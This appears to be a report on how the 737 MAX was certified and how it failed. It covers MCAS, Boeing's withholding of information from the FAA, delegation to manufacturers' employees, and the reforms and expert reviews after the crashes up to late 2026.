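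The FAA published its conditions for the aircraft's return on 20 November 2020. EASA declined to adopt them and issued EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021) the following January. Both authorities required the same new software and wiring changes, but EASA added two conditions of its own:

- Airlines had to put coloured caps on the circuit breakers for the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, so that pilots could find the breakers and stop a false warning.
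- Pilots could not fly certain high-precision approaches, because tests of sensor failures had not fully supported their safety.

EASA also got Boeing to agree to make the aircraft less dependent on its two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing was to introduce the change on a later version, the 737-10, and then fit it to MAX aircraft already in service. EASA did not consider the existing arrangement unsafe once the mandatory changes were in place, so it was asking for more than it required to lift the grounding.

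### Validation since the crashes

The formal limits on validation are largely still in place. According to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page, the current procedures took effect in November 2023, with an amendment in June 2025. They are still meant to reduce the second authority's involvement.

The published lists of subjects that each authority may examine have changed more. In September 2021 EASA added systems that an aircraft needs to meet the rules on its handling. MCAS was such a system, so a similar function on a new American airliner should now attract EASA's attention, if someone identifies it as such a system. In April 2022 the FAA added human factors to its list for European airliners. The latest European list, EASA (2025), also covers how companies catch mistaken requirements before the software team receives them.

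EASA's practice may have changed more than the legal text. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, says that the legal framework is harmonised but that EASA's treatment of aircraft from different countries varies with political circumstances, appetite for risk and events such as the MAX grounding. The source is a company blog, so it is weak evidence of how much more EASA now checks.

### One standard and several authorities

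EASA lists software development among the subjects it may examine on an American airliner, but drops it if the manufacturer has applied DO-178C and any relevant supplements. Machine learning stays on the list because the guidance for it is unfinished. Sharing a standard frees EASA's specialists to work on subjects where the authorities differ.

Separate authorities can also act on different judgements of the same evidence. China and EASA could ground the MAX without the FAA's consent, and EASA could keep it out of European service until it had finished its own review. A single world authority that made the FAA's judgement in March 2019 would have kept the aircraft flying everywhere until it reversed that judgement.

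But shared rules can lead authorities to make the same mistakes. EASA's version of the changed product rule, like the FAA's, let Boeing keep the 737's old alerting system, so EASA's approval was not an independent check on that question. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA revise the rule together with other authorities, which takes longer than changing it alone. A common software standard also doesn't help when every authority receives the same incomplete account of what the software is for.

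Aviation therefore has no single enforcer, even for one airliner. Its maker must satisfy several authorities, each controlling access to a market the maker can hardly do without. These authorities accept much of the same evidence, so the maker has little to gain by looking for a lenient one. For passengers, the second authority is an independent safeguard only to the extent that it has the information, staff and willingness to disagree with the first.

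## What failed in the certification of the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, after engineers at Boeing and the agency found that it met the rules in its certification basis. A second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, a flight control function that pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

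### What MCAS did

Boeing created the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to satisfy an airworthiness rule that limits how the force on the control column may change as a manoeuvre becomes tighter. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) explains that wind tunnel tests showed the MAX would break this rule. The size and position of its new engines made it tend to pitch up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing looked for an aerodynamic remedy, found none that worked, and turned to software from the supplier Rockwell Collins.

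The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that trims the aircraft nose-up or nose-down. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, an automatic trim function that the 737 already had. A description published by the Senate Commerce Committee, together with the record of the crashes, shows how the original version behaved:

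1. MCAS became active if the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed.
2. It moved the stabiliser to lower the nose.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS could activate again.

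The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage. MCAS used only one of them at a time, so it could not detect an error by comparing their readings. If that sensor kept wrongly showing a high angle, MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

The Lion Air aircraft had a refurbished sensor whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. On the flight before the accident, a third pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which cut electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next crew countered more than 20 activations before the aircraft hit the sea.

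The Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cutout switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail stopped them from turning the stabiliser's hand wheel. They appear to have restored electric power to use the trim switches, and MCAS activated a final time.

### Why Boeing classified a malfunction as major

Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for steep, tightening turns at high speed, and limited its movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. A movement of that size caused no significant handling difficulty in a simulator. The engineers also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure with an existing checklist. They therefore classified a malfunction of MCAS as major, two grades below catastrophic.

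The rest of the design followed from that classification. A single sensor is usually reliable enough for a major condition, and the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so Boeing did not have to connect the second sensor. The classification also put the software at Level C. According to Hampton and Daniels, it did not require detailed analysis of how individual components might fail, so Boeing did not test what a faulty sensor would do to other systems, or what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly.

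The same sensor fed the airspeed, altitude and stall warning systems. When it failed, the pilots faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude before MCAS moved the stabiliser. The classification was based on the assumption that pilots would see a runaway stabiliser, but the failure first looked like unreliable airspeed.

Boeing already had a reason to doubt its assumption about the pilots. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. One trial is weak evidence about pilots in general, but a test pilot is unlikely to be slower than most. The trial took place more than three years before Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

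Some people still blamed the crews. Congressman Sam Graves claimed in 2019 that pilots trained in the US would have coped. Hampton and Daniels cite an experiment reported by Aviation Week in which an American MAX crew re-created the Ethiopian emergency in a simulator. The crew recovered only by using a technique that the MAX's flight manual did not describe. Better piloting or maintenance might have prevented one or both accidents, but Boeing had made the design's safety depend on every crew responding promptly and correctly.

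### The extension to low speed

Further testing showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed, as it approached a stall. On 30 March 2016 the programme's general manager and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times the original limit. The engineers considered an unwanted movement less dangerous at low speed than at high speed, so they ran no new simulator tests of the hazard. They also did not repeat their analyses of single and multiple failures.

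The Joint Authorities Technical Review described the change as going "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The old reasoning might have held for one short movement at low speed, but MCAS could now make several large movements in succession, and an aircraft gains speed when its nose is down.

Teal told investigators from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to counter it in the simulator. He relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. If his account is right, Boeing's management did not understand the function that the FAA was supposed to assess.

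Some of Boeing's engineers had noticed the danger. In December 2015 an authorized representative, one of the Boeing employees who performed FAA functions, asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly countered a pilot's trim on a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty readings. Another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim. Something very similar happened on both accident flights. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation".

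After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed seven safety issues that the redesign had to address. The first four were the single sensor, the repeated commands, the amount of stabiliser movement and the pilots' ability to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

The FAA certified a design with these faults because Boeing withheld information, the agency delegated badly, it lacked knowledge and sometimes the will to act, and the rules allowed too much.

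### What Boeing withheld

Boeing had a financial reason to draw little attention to MCAS. It recognised early on that MCAS might lead the FAA to require simulator training for pilots of the previous model. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, that requirement would have forced Boeing to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so this one contract put between $200 million and nearly $400 million at stake.

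MCAS took up two lines in the 482 slides for a May 2012 meeting to familiarise the FAA with the aircraft, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The following June, Boeing staff noted in meeting minutes that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing's lawyers later said the company was not hiding the function's existence from the FAA, because the team had also decided to keep using the name MCAS. The minutes still show that staff chose their description partly to avoid scrutiny.

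In 2016, Boeing approved the more powerful version of MCAS and, within hours, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign. In January 2021, the company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The US Department of Justice cited "misleading statements, half-truths and omissions".

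Boeing's concealment explains only part of what the FAA missed. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, FAA test pilots who flew the MAX in the last months of certification knew that MCAS now worked at low speed. The FAA also received Boeing's formal risk assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, before it issued the certificate, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). But Boeing did not submit documents on the changes to MCAS.

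### How the FAA delegated the work

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks (about a third) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it issued the certificate, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure takes these figures from the inspector general, and they count routine and difficult tasks equally. An authority may reasonably delegate more as it comes to understand a design, so an increase during a project is not in itself alarming.

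The FAA originally kept the system safety documents that covered MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated them to Boeing without understanding the design. The FAA engineer who recommended the delegation did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans from the start, which did not appear to be common with other companies.

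Some of Boeing's representatives did not feel free to judge as the FAA would. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. Respondents may not have been typical of the whole unit, and two senior managers on the MAX dismissed the problem as insignificant. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office, treated the concerns about Boeing's unit in its timeline of the certification as general concerns that may have affected the MAX. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that alleged pressure on its unit members, according to HSToday.

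The clearest evidence against the arrangement concerns what representatives knew and did not pass on:

- At least four knew about the test pilot's response of more than 10 seconds.
- One agreed in 2013 to present MCAS as an addition to speed trim.
- One raised the concerns about repeated activation and faulty readings in 2016.
- One knew from 2017 that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the fleet.

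House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Staying silent did not always break a rule, and the investigators found no specific requirement to report the simulator result. The representative who complained in 2016 noticed the danger and raised it, which is much of what the public would want. But this person had to persuade colleagues at Boeing, and when they disagreed, the complaint went no further.

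### What the FAA lacked

The FAA's Boeing office had only one engineer for about every 60 of the company's representatives. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted six senior engineers in the office, which had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new to the work. Even a very capable engineer in that position would have had to rely on Boeing to identify which changes were significant, and Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the FAA did.

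The FAA also failed to share information internally. Its test pilots knew about the low-speed change, but the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Delegation did not cause this failure, because all of them worked for the FAA.

FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour. The specialists had objected to the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and to a change in the 787's lightning protection. Neither dispute concerned MCAS, and managers may sometimes have good reasons to disagree with a specialist. But in a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and 69% of those who did said they were comfortable reporting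 safety concerns. The results suggest that employees could raise a concern with their immediate managers but doubted that senior officials would act on it.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

The FAA's response to the Lion Air accident is a separate test of its judgement, because by then it knew that MCAS had been involved. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but its staff had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft of the order.

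In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. That month Boeing told the agency that it had not repeated its failure analyses after the 2016 redesign. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The decision was less reckless than the estimate makes it sound, because the estimate spread the 15 crashes over decades and assumed that nobody fixed the fault. If the crashes came at an even rate over 30 years, there would be one every two years, and about a one in five chance of another during a six-month repair. The estimate implied a lower chance than that, because fewer than 400 aircraft were flying and Boeing expected to build many more. The FAA also hoped that the new instructions would help the pilots.

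However, the estimate depended on assumptions about how pilots would react. HSToday reports that the inspector general later found the FAA's steps consistent with its own process for assessing risk after an accident, but that the agency had lacked data on pilots' reactions. It relied instead on an assumption about pilots that the Lion Air accident had just called into question. The second crash came three months after the estimate. The FAA could have avoided that risk by grounding the fleet until it had better evidence, though this would have been expensive for airlines and Boeing.

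Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. If so, the agency's most important finding about the MAX had not properly reached the official responsible for acting on it.

The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in early 2019 but never finished the review, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. A draft dated 8 February identified no breach of FAA regulations.

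This is hard to reconcile with the risk estimate. The rule on system failures permits a catastrophic condition only if nobody expects it to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type, and the FAA now expected about 15 crashes. One explanation is that the judgement of compliance still depended on Boeing's classification of an MCAS malfunction as major, for which the rule accepted the single sensor. The crashes had shown that the classification was wrong, but the FAA had not yet changed it.

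### Software that met unsafe requirements

No inquiry has shown that the MCAS software failed to meet its requirements. Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, two software safety specialists quoted in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (Appicharla, 2023), argue that the software correctly implemented requirements that called for full nose-down trim after a sensor failure.

An auditor working to DO-178C would have started from a requirement to move the stabiliser when the measured angle of attack exceeded the threshold, traced it to the code and checked the tests. In one test, the engineers would supply a high reading and confirm that the program lowered the nose. The program responds the same way whether the reading is true or comes from a broken sensor, so it would pass. It would also pass a test of repeated activation if the requirements called for the system to activate repeatedly.

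Developing the software to Level A would have meant more checks, but against the same requirements. Classifying the malfunction as catastrophic would have helped because the ban on single failures would have applied, and Boeing would have had to change the system so that one faulty sensor could not cause a crash.

Boeing had broader requirements that MCAS broke. One was that the function should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane", and another was that it should not interfere with recovery from a dive. A programmer cannot test code against the word "objectionable", so engineers have to turn it into precise requirements, then run tests with pilots and simulated failures to check that those requirements achieve the aim. ARP4754 covers this work, which comes before DO-178C applies.

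Daniels and Tudor conclude that the industry should concentrate on writing better requirements, with help from formal methods. Appicharla objects that this is too narrow because it leaves out managerial and organisational decisions, whose effects may stay hidden for years. The MAX supports this objection. Formal methods can show that a set of requirements is complete and consistent, but those requirements can still include a dangerous instruction to rely on a single sensor. Boeing's engineers had identified the problem in plain English, and the company decided not to act.

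Another program on the MAX, the "AOA Disagree" alert, did contain an error. It should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but the supplier had accidentally made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing missed the error when it tested the software in July 2015. The company recognised it in August 2017 but planned to wait until 2020 to correct it, and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines or the FAA. Boeing did not classify the alert as critical to safety. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have warned the pilots of a faulty sensor.

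The rules also failed more generally. Boeing concluded in its safety analysis of the stabiliser trim system, which the FAA (2022) later published, that the changes met every applicable FAA and EASA requirement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every rule may not ensure safety, because nobody can write a rule for every interaction. It recommended designs that remove hazards rather than rely on pilots to handle them, and reassessing how long pilots need to respond when several alarms sound at once. The rule on changed products added to the problem by limiting how much of the aircraft anyone had to reassess.

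### Where the inquiries disagree

The main inquiries agree on much of what happened. They differ more on whether it discredits the system:

| Inquiry | View of the certification process | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Needs modernising; compliance may not ensure safety | No position on the principle; criticised staffing and communication |
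| Transportation Department's special committee, January 2020 | Broadly sound | Broadly defended |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, September 2020 | "Fundamentally flawed" | Excessive; weakened the FAA's oversight |
| Department of Transportation OIG, February 2021 | Boeing and the FAA followed it, but the guidance was inadequate | Did not make unit members independent enough |

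The special committee reported on 16 January 2020, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Its task was to review the certification process as a whole, and it emphasised that the FAA remains responsible for finding compliance, whoever does the work. That is legally correct, but the FAA cannot carry out this responsibility without knowing what its representatives know. The committee also reported before the House investigators and the inspector general published most of their evidence about MCAS. Its defence of delegation is therefore more persuasive about the system in general than about its use on the MAX.

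The House investigators had the fullest record, with an estimated 600,000 pages of documents and two dozen interviews. Their report quotes internal messages that explain why Boeing acted as it did. But Democratic staff wrote it. They also examined only Boeing's delegation, so the report cannot show whether other companies' units had the same problems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had more technical experience and members from outside the US, but it had only about four months to complete its review.

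The inspector general's audit is the hardest to dismiss as partisan. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the agency's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old designs. Republicans as well as Democrats criticised the FAA. A Senate Commerce Committee staff report, produced under a Republican chairman, concluded that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's work on the MAX. If they did, the audit may understate the agency's failings.

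These conclusions are mostly compatible. Delegation may have helped produce very safe aircraft for decades and still have worked badly at one company under heavy commercial pressure. The House staff's stronger claim, that excessive delegation itself made the public less safe, depends on how well the FAA would have done the delegated work.

### Certification without delegation

Ending delegation would have made little difference to the software audit. According to Hampton and Daniels, even before Boeing had its organisation-wide authority, the FAA would not have directly audited Level C software from an established supplier. An FAA auditor would also have found that the program met its requirements.

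The safety assessment is a better candidate. If the FAA had kept it, one of its own engineers would have had to approve the "major" classification. But that engineer might have worked from the same incomplete account and the same assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. The engineer who recommended handing the work to Boeing had already reviewed the assessment without learning about the greater stabiliser movement.

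The outcome would probably have been different if the FAA had had full information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would likely have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. An engineer who had to make the finding personally would also have had more reason to ask for those details. Even so, the disputes over the rudder cables and lightning protection show that a specialist's objection might not have prevailed.

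Without any delegation, the FAA would also have had to hire far more people, delay the aircraft, or examine only a small sample of the evidence. A sample might have left out MCAS, since Boeing had described it as a small extension of an existing system.

The older form of delegation might have helped somewhat. In June 2016, nine months before the FAA issued the certificate, a representative worried about repeated activation. If that person had been a designated engineering representative, the FAA would have appointed them and they would have been in regular contact with one of its specialists. They would still have been on Boeing's payroll and might still have stayed silent, but they could have called the specialist without first winning the argument inside the company.

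## Changes to delegation after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. Under the Act, a company with an ODA may not stop a unit member from contacting the FAA. Congress kept the ODA system but gave the FAA back some decisions that companies had been making about their own unit members, and limited what the agency may delegate.

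### The end of the duty to delegate

After the crashes, Congress partly reversed its own policy on delegation. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification to manufacturers' employees. In October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, a new law required the agency to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's procedures manual. The FAA could limit a function only after an inspection or other investigation showed the need, and it then had to help the company regain full authority.

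That law came too late to affect the 737 MAX's certification, but it would have made it harder for the FAA to take work back from Boeing afterwards. The 2020 Act repealed both duties. The U.S. Code also requires the FAA to audit each ODA unit at least once every seven years. That is a long interval, since the MAX went from application to certificate in only about five years.

### Approval of unit members

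Under the original ODA rules, companies appointed their own unit members. Since January 2022, companies that design aircraft, engines or other aviation equipment have only been able to nominate them. Under Section 44741 of the U.S. Code, the FAA has 30 days to approve or reject each nominee and may not delegate that decision to the company. The agency sets minimum qualifications based on technical skill, knowledge of the rules, any recent serious enforcement action and "good moral character". It can withdraw an approval at any time.

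Engineers already in an airliner manufacturer's unit did not have to apply again, but the FAA had to finish reviewing their qualifications within 18 months of starting. It could bar anyone who was not qualified.

The provision restores part of the older DER system, in which the FAA chose the engineers. But an FAA specialist used to learn about a DER by working with them for years, whereas a 30-day review of an application is mostly a check of credentials. The FAA has to brief Congress on whether it meets the deadline and why it rejected anyone. In 2024 Congress extended these briefings to 2028, but the law does not require the FAA to publish the figures, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it ever rejects anyone.

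### Interference and direct contact

Some of Boeing's unit members had reported undue pressure before the crashes. The Act made it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and a supervisor who does so is personally liable for a civil penalty.

The U.S. Code defines interference narrowly as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, or the presence of other duties that conflict with the FAA work. Threatening an engineer clearly breaks the law, but quietly giving the engineer a smaller pay rise may not. Unit members must report interference to an office within the company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA.

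The right to contact the FAA directly matters more in practice, because a worried engineer no longer has to persuade colleagues first. The FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise the unit members who make findings at manufacturers of large airliners and their engines. These advisers must stay in regular contact with the members and monitor their work, much as FAA specialists did with DERs.

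Neither change obliges a unit member to pass on everything they know. Under the Act, the Boeing representatives who knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS would have had the right to call the FAA, but they would still have had to choose to. In 2024 Congress added a requirement, now in 49 U.S.C. § 44736, that every company with an ODA give its unit members recurrent training on their professional obligations and on how to report safety concerns.

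Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains that the Act also gave workers in aviation manufacturing the protection against retaliation that airline employees already had. The Act directed the FAA to set up a confidential reporting programme for its own engineers and inspectors.

### Assumptions about pilots

The FAA delegated the safety documents on MCAS without validating Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. Section 44702 of the U.S. Code now prohibits the FAA from delegating any finding of compliance on a "critical system design feature", or the review of its safety assessment, until the agency has validated the assumptions about human behaviour. A critical system design feature is one whose failure, alone or in combination with other failures, could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. The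 prohibition does not cover routine tasks, and the FAA decides which tasks are routine.

The law might not have caught MCAS. Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as major, one grade below hazardous, and under that classification MCAS would not have counted as critical. The law's test is what a failure *could* do, however the applicant classifies it, but an FAA engineer who accepted Boeing's classification would have had no reason to keep the work rather than delegate it.

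### What manufacturers must disclose

Two of the Act's disclosure rules deal with this problem better because they do not depend on how anyone classifies a failure, and MCAS falls under both. Under section 44704 of the U.S. Code, an airliner manufacturer must give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that changes the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the pilots. It must also disclose any handling quality that would fail to comply with the rules without the help of software.

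A third rule covers failures that the company "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing could have argued that one test pilot's bad result in a simulator was not the company's conclusion.

Throughout the project, the manufacturer must also report any discovery or design change that would materially alter what it has submitted, and the FAA must set milestones for considering whether a system has become novel or unusual. These provisions address the 2016 redesign of MCAS. The pilots' manuals must now describe any such system and explain how to respond when it fails, so Boeing could not again ask to leave MCAS out of them.

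A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A simulator requirement would have cost Boeing roughly that much on each of the 200 aircraft Southwest Airlines had ordered, so the fine alone would probably not have deterred Boeing. The FAA's power to refuse or revoke the certificate is a much greater threat, though the agency would be reluctant to use it over one omission. The Act also addresses Boeing's motive more directly by restricting what manufacturers may promise about pilot training before the FAA has set the requirements.

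Congress also created an appeal process for certification disputes, open to both FAA employees and manufacturers. A specialist whose manager sides with the company can now take the dispute up to the head of aviation safety, who must give written reasons for the decision. During the appeal, senior officials must disclose any private contact with the company about the dispute.

### The expert panel of 2024

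The Act required the FAA to convene a panel within 30 days to review airliner manufacturers' ODAs. The FAA took more than two years to do so, and the panel first met in March 2023. Congress required 24 members, including people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies with ODAs. The panel could make a recommendation only if at least 18 members supported it.

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven employee surveys by the company and two unions, and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. Some Boeing employees said company lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel's methods were mostly qualitative, so its report is good evidence that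 certain problems existed but not of how common they were.

Boeing had made real changes. In 2021 it separated the administration of its ODA from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it set up an ombudsperson programme for unit members. The panel thought that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but not removed them:

- Managers could still affect unit members' salaries and their ranking for furloughs.
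- Some members who had raised concerns said that their managers had treated them differently afterwards or changed their assignments.
- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.
- The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay could take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

Most of this would be hard to punish as "blatant or egregious" interference. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms worked, and Boeing provided none.

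The ban on interference led some employees to see heated discussions about compliance as interference, and made some hesitant to discuss compliance with colleagues at all. If, as Downer argues, engineers share much of what they know about a system in conversation, a unit member cut off from those conversations may be more independent but less well informed.

Unit members' contact with the FAA had improved, and the panel described a good, familiar working relationship between them. But it found that the FAA sometimes used this relationship to ask about matters outside the members' delegated functions, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers, and recommended that the FAA stop doing so. An authority has reason to ask such questions if it wants to know what is happening inside a company, but colleagues may confide less in an engineer they see as an informant.

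FAA employees also described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled the agency's oversight team and the unit members without consulting either. The report does not date these cases, so some may have preceded the Act.

None of the 53 recommendations would end delegation, and 44 were for Boeing alone. Those for Boeing included creating a more independent process for investigating reports, giving unit members a clear way to dispute retaliation, and recruiting more members because experienced ones were leaving. The panel asked the FAA to make managers consult its oversight team before deciding a dispute and to do more to retain its own staff. The panel gave Boeing six months to prepare an action plan but had no power to enforce it.

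### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, the plug filling an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that others could repair rivets, and closed it without putting the bolts back.

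The approved design included the bolts, so the failure was in production rather than design approval. The accident is therefore weak evidence about how well Boeing's unit members judge designs, but better evidence about what happens when the FAA takes back a task. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, including this one. But the cabin lining hides those bolts by the time an aircraft is ready for its certificate, so someone had to notice the mistake earlier, on the production line. The Board also faulted the FAA's surveillance of Boeing's production.

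### The return of airworthiness certificates to Boeing

Boeing kept its ODA after the crashes. The FAA withdrew one function from it, issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft, and later gave that back in stages:

- **2019:** The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates for the 737 MAX.
- **2022:** It did the same for the 787, because of production defects. It also renewed Boeing's ODA, for three years.
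- **1 June 2025:** A second three-year renewal took effect.
- **29 September 2025:** Boeing and the FAA began to issue certificates in alternate weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft, as the FAA (2025) had announced.
- **20 July 2026:** Boeing resumed the task for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

The FAA (2026) reported that, over eight months of alternating weekly with Boeing, it saw similar findings about production quality whichever of them issued the certificates. The door-plug accident supports the agency's argument that its inspectors would be more useful earlier in the manufacturing process, where they could watch critical assembly work.

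The comparison is less convincing as a forecast because Boeing knew which weeks were its own, knew the FAA was comparing the results, and had good reason to be careful while trying to regain the task. The FAA published no figures with its decision. Even if both sides inspect equally well, there is a case for having the FAA issue the certificates. A unit member who refuses a certificate delays a delivery by their own employer, which an FAA inspector does not, and in 2024 some members still feared the consequences of unwelcome decisions.

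None of these decisions changed who approves designs. The original MCAS was part of the approved design, so even a perfect inspection would have passed every new MAX. The relevant safeguards for design work are the limits on delegation and the disclosure rules in the 2020 Act.

### Recommendations still open

The inspector general made 14 recommendations in a 2021 audit, and the FAA agreed with all of them. The recommendation to update the changed product rule, which determines how much of an altered aircraft must meet current requirements, remains open. The 2020 Act only partly makes up for this delay by requiring a manufacturer to disclose a function like MCAS even on an old design. Under the changed product rule, the manufacturer can still leave unchanged parts out of the review, including a sensor on which the new function depends.

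A newer audit by the inspector general, published in October 2024, concluded that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. The expert panel had similar doubts about whether the FAA could oversee the safety management systems that the Act requires of manufacturers, in which a company looks for hazards in its own operations and tracks whether its remedies work. Here too, the FAA would mostly be checking a company's procedures, and it would need people who can tell whether a well-documented system actually works.

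### Delays to new aircraft

Three Boeing airliners have waited years for certification since the crashes:

| Aircraft | Status in early December 2026 | Main explanations for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 737-7 | Certified on 3 August 2026 | Technical problems, closer scrutiny, the pandemic, new certification procedures |
| 737-10 | Certified on 20 October 2026 | Further testing and safety reviews, changes to the angle-of-attack system |
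| 777-9 | Not certified | Most recently, its engines |

The 737-7 first flew in March 2018, more than eight years before it received its certificate. The FAA required new flight control software, better cockpit alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system that would not overheat, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). Stephanie Pope, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, attributed the delay to unspecified challenges, the pandemic and the move to new certification processes.

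Boeing could have had the certificate sooner if the FAA had granted a temporary exemption for the anti-ice system, but the company withdrew its request in January 2024, after the door-plug accident. That part of the delay made the aircraft safer, and it resulted from an ordinary design rule that predates the 2020 Act.

Boeing (2026) says the 737-10 made nearly 1,000 test flights before it was approved. The aircraft has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which EASA had sought as a condition of its longer-term confidence in the MAX. The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first 737-10 in 2027, after what *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026) calls a five-year wait.

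The 777-9, the first version of the 777X family, is the hardest case to interpret. In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the aircraft's latest delay on GE Aerospace's engines, which had not yet been certified, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, a report on the German site airliners.de. dpa-AFX's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026) reported that some tests might slip. In late November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* said that certification was heading for another delay and that Boeing, the FAA and GE Aerospace were not commenting.

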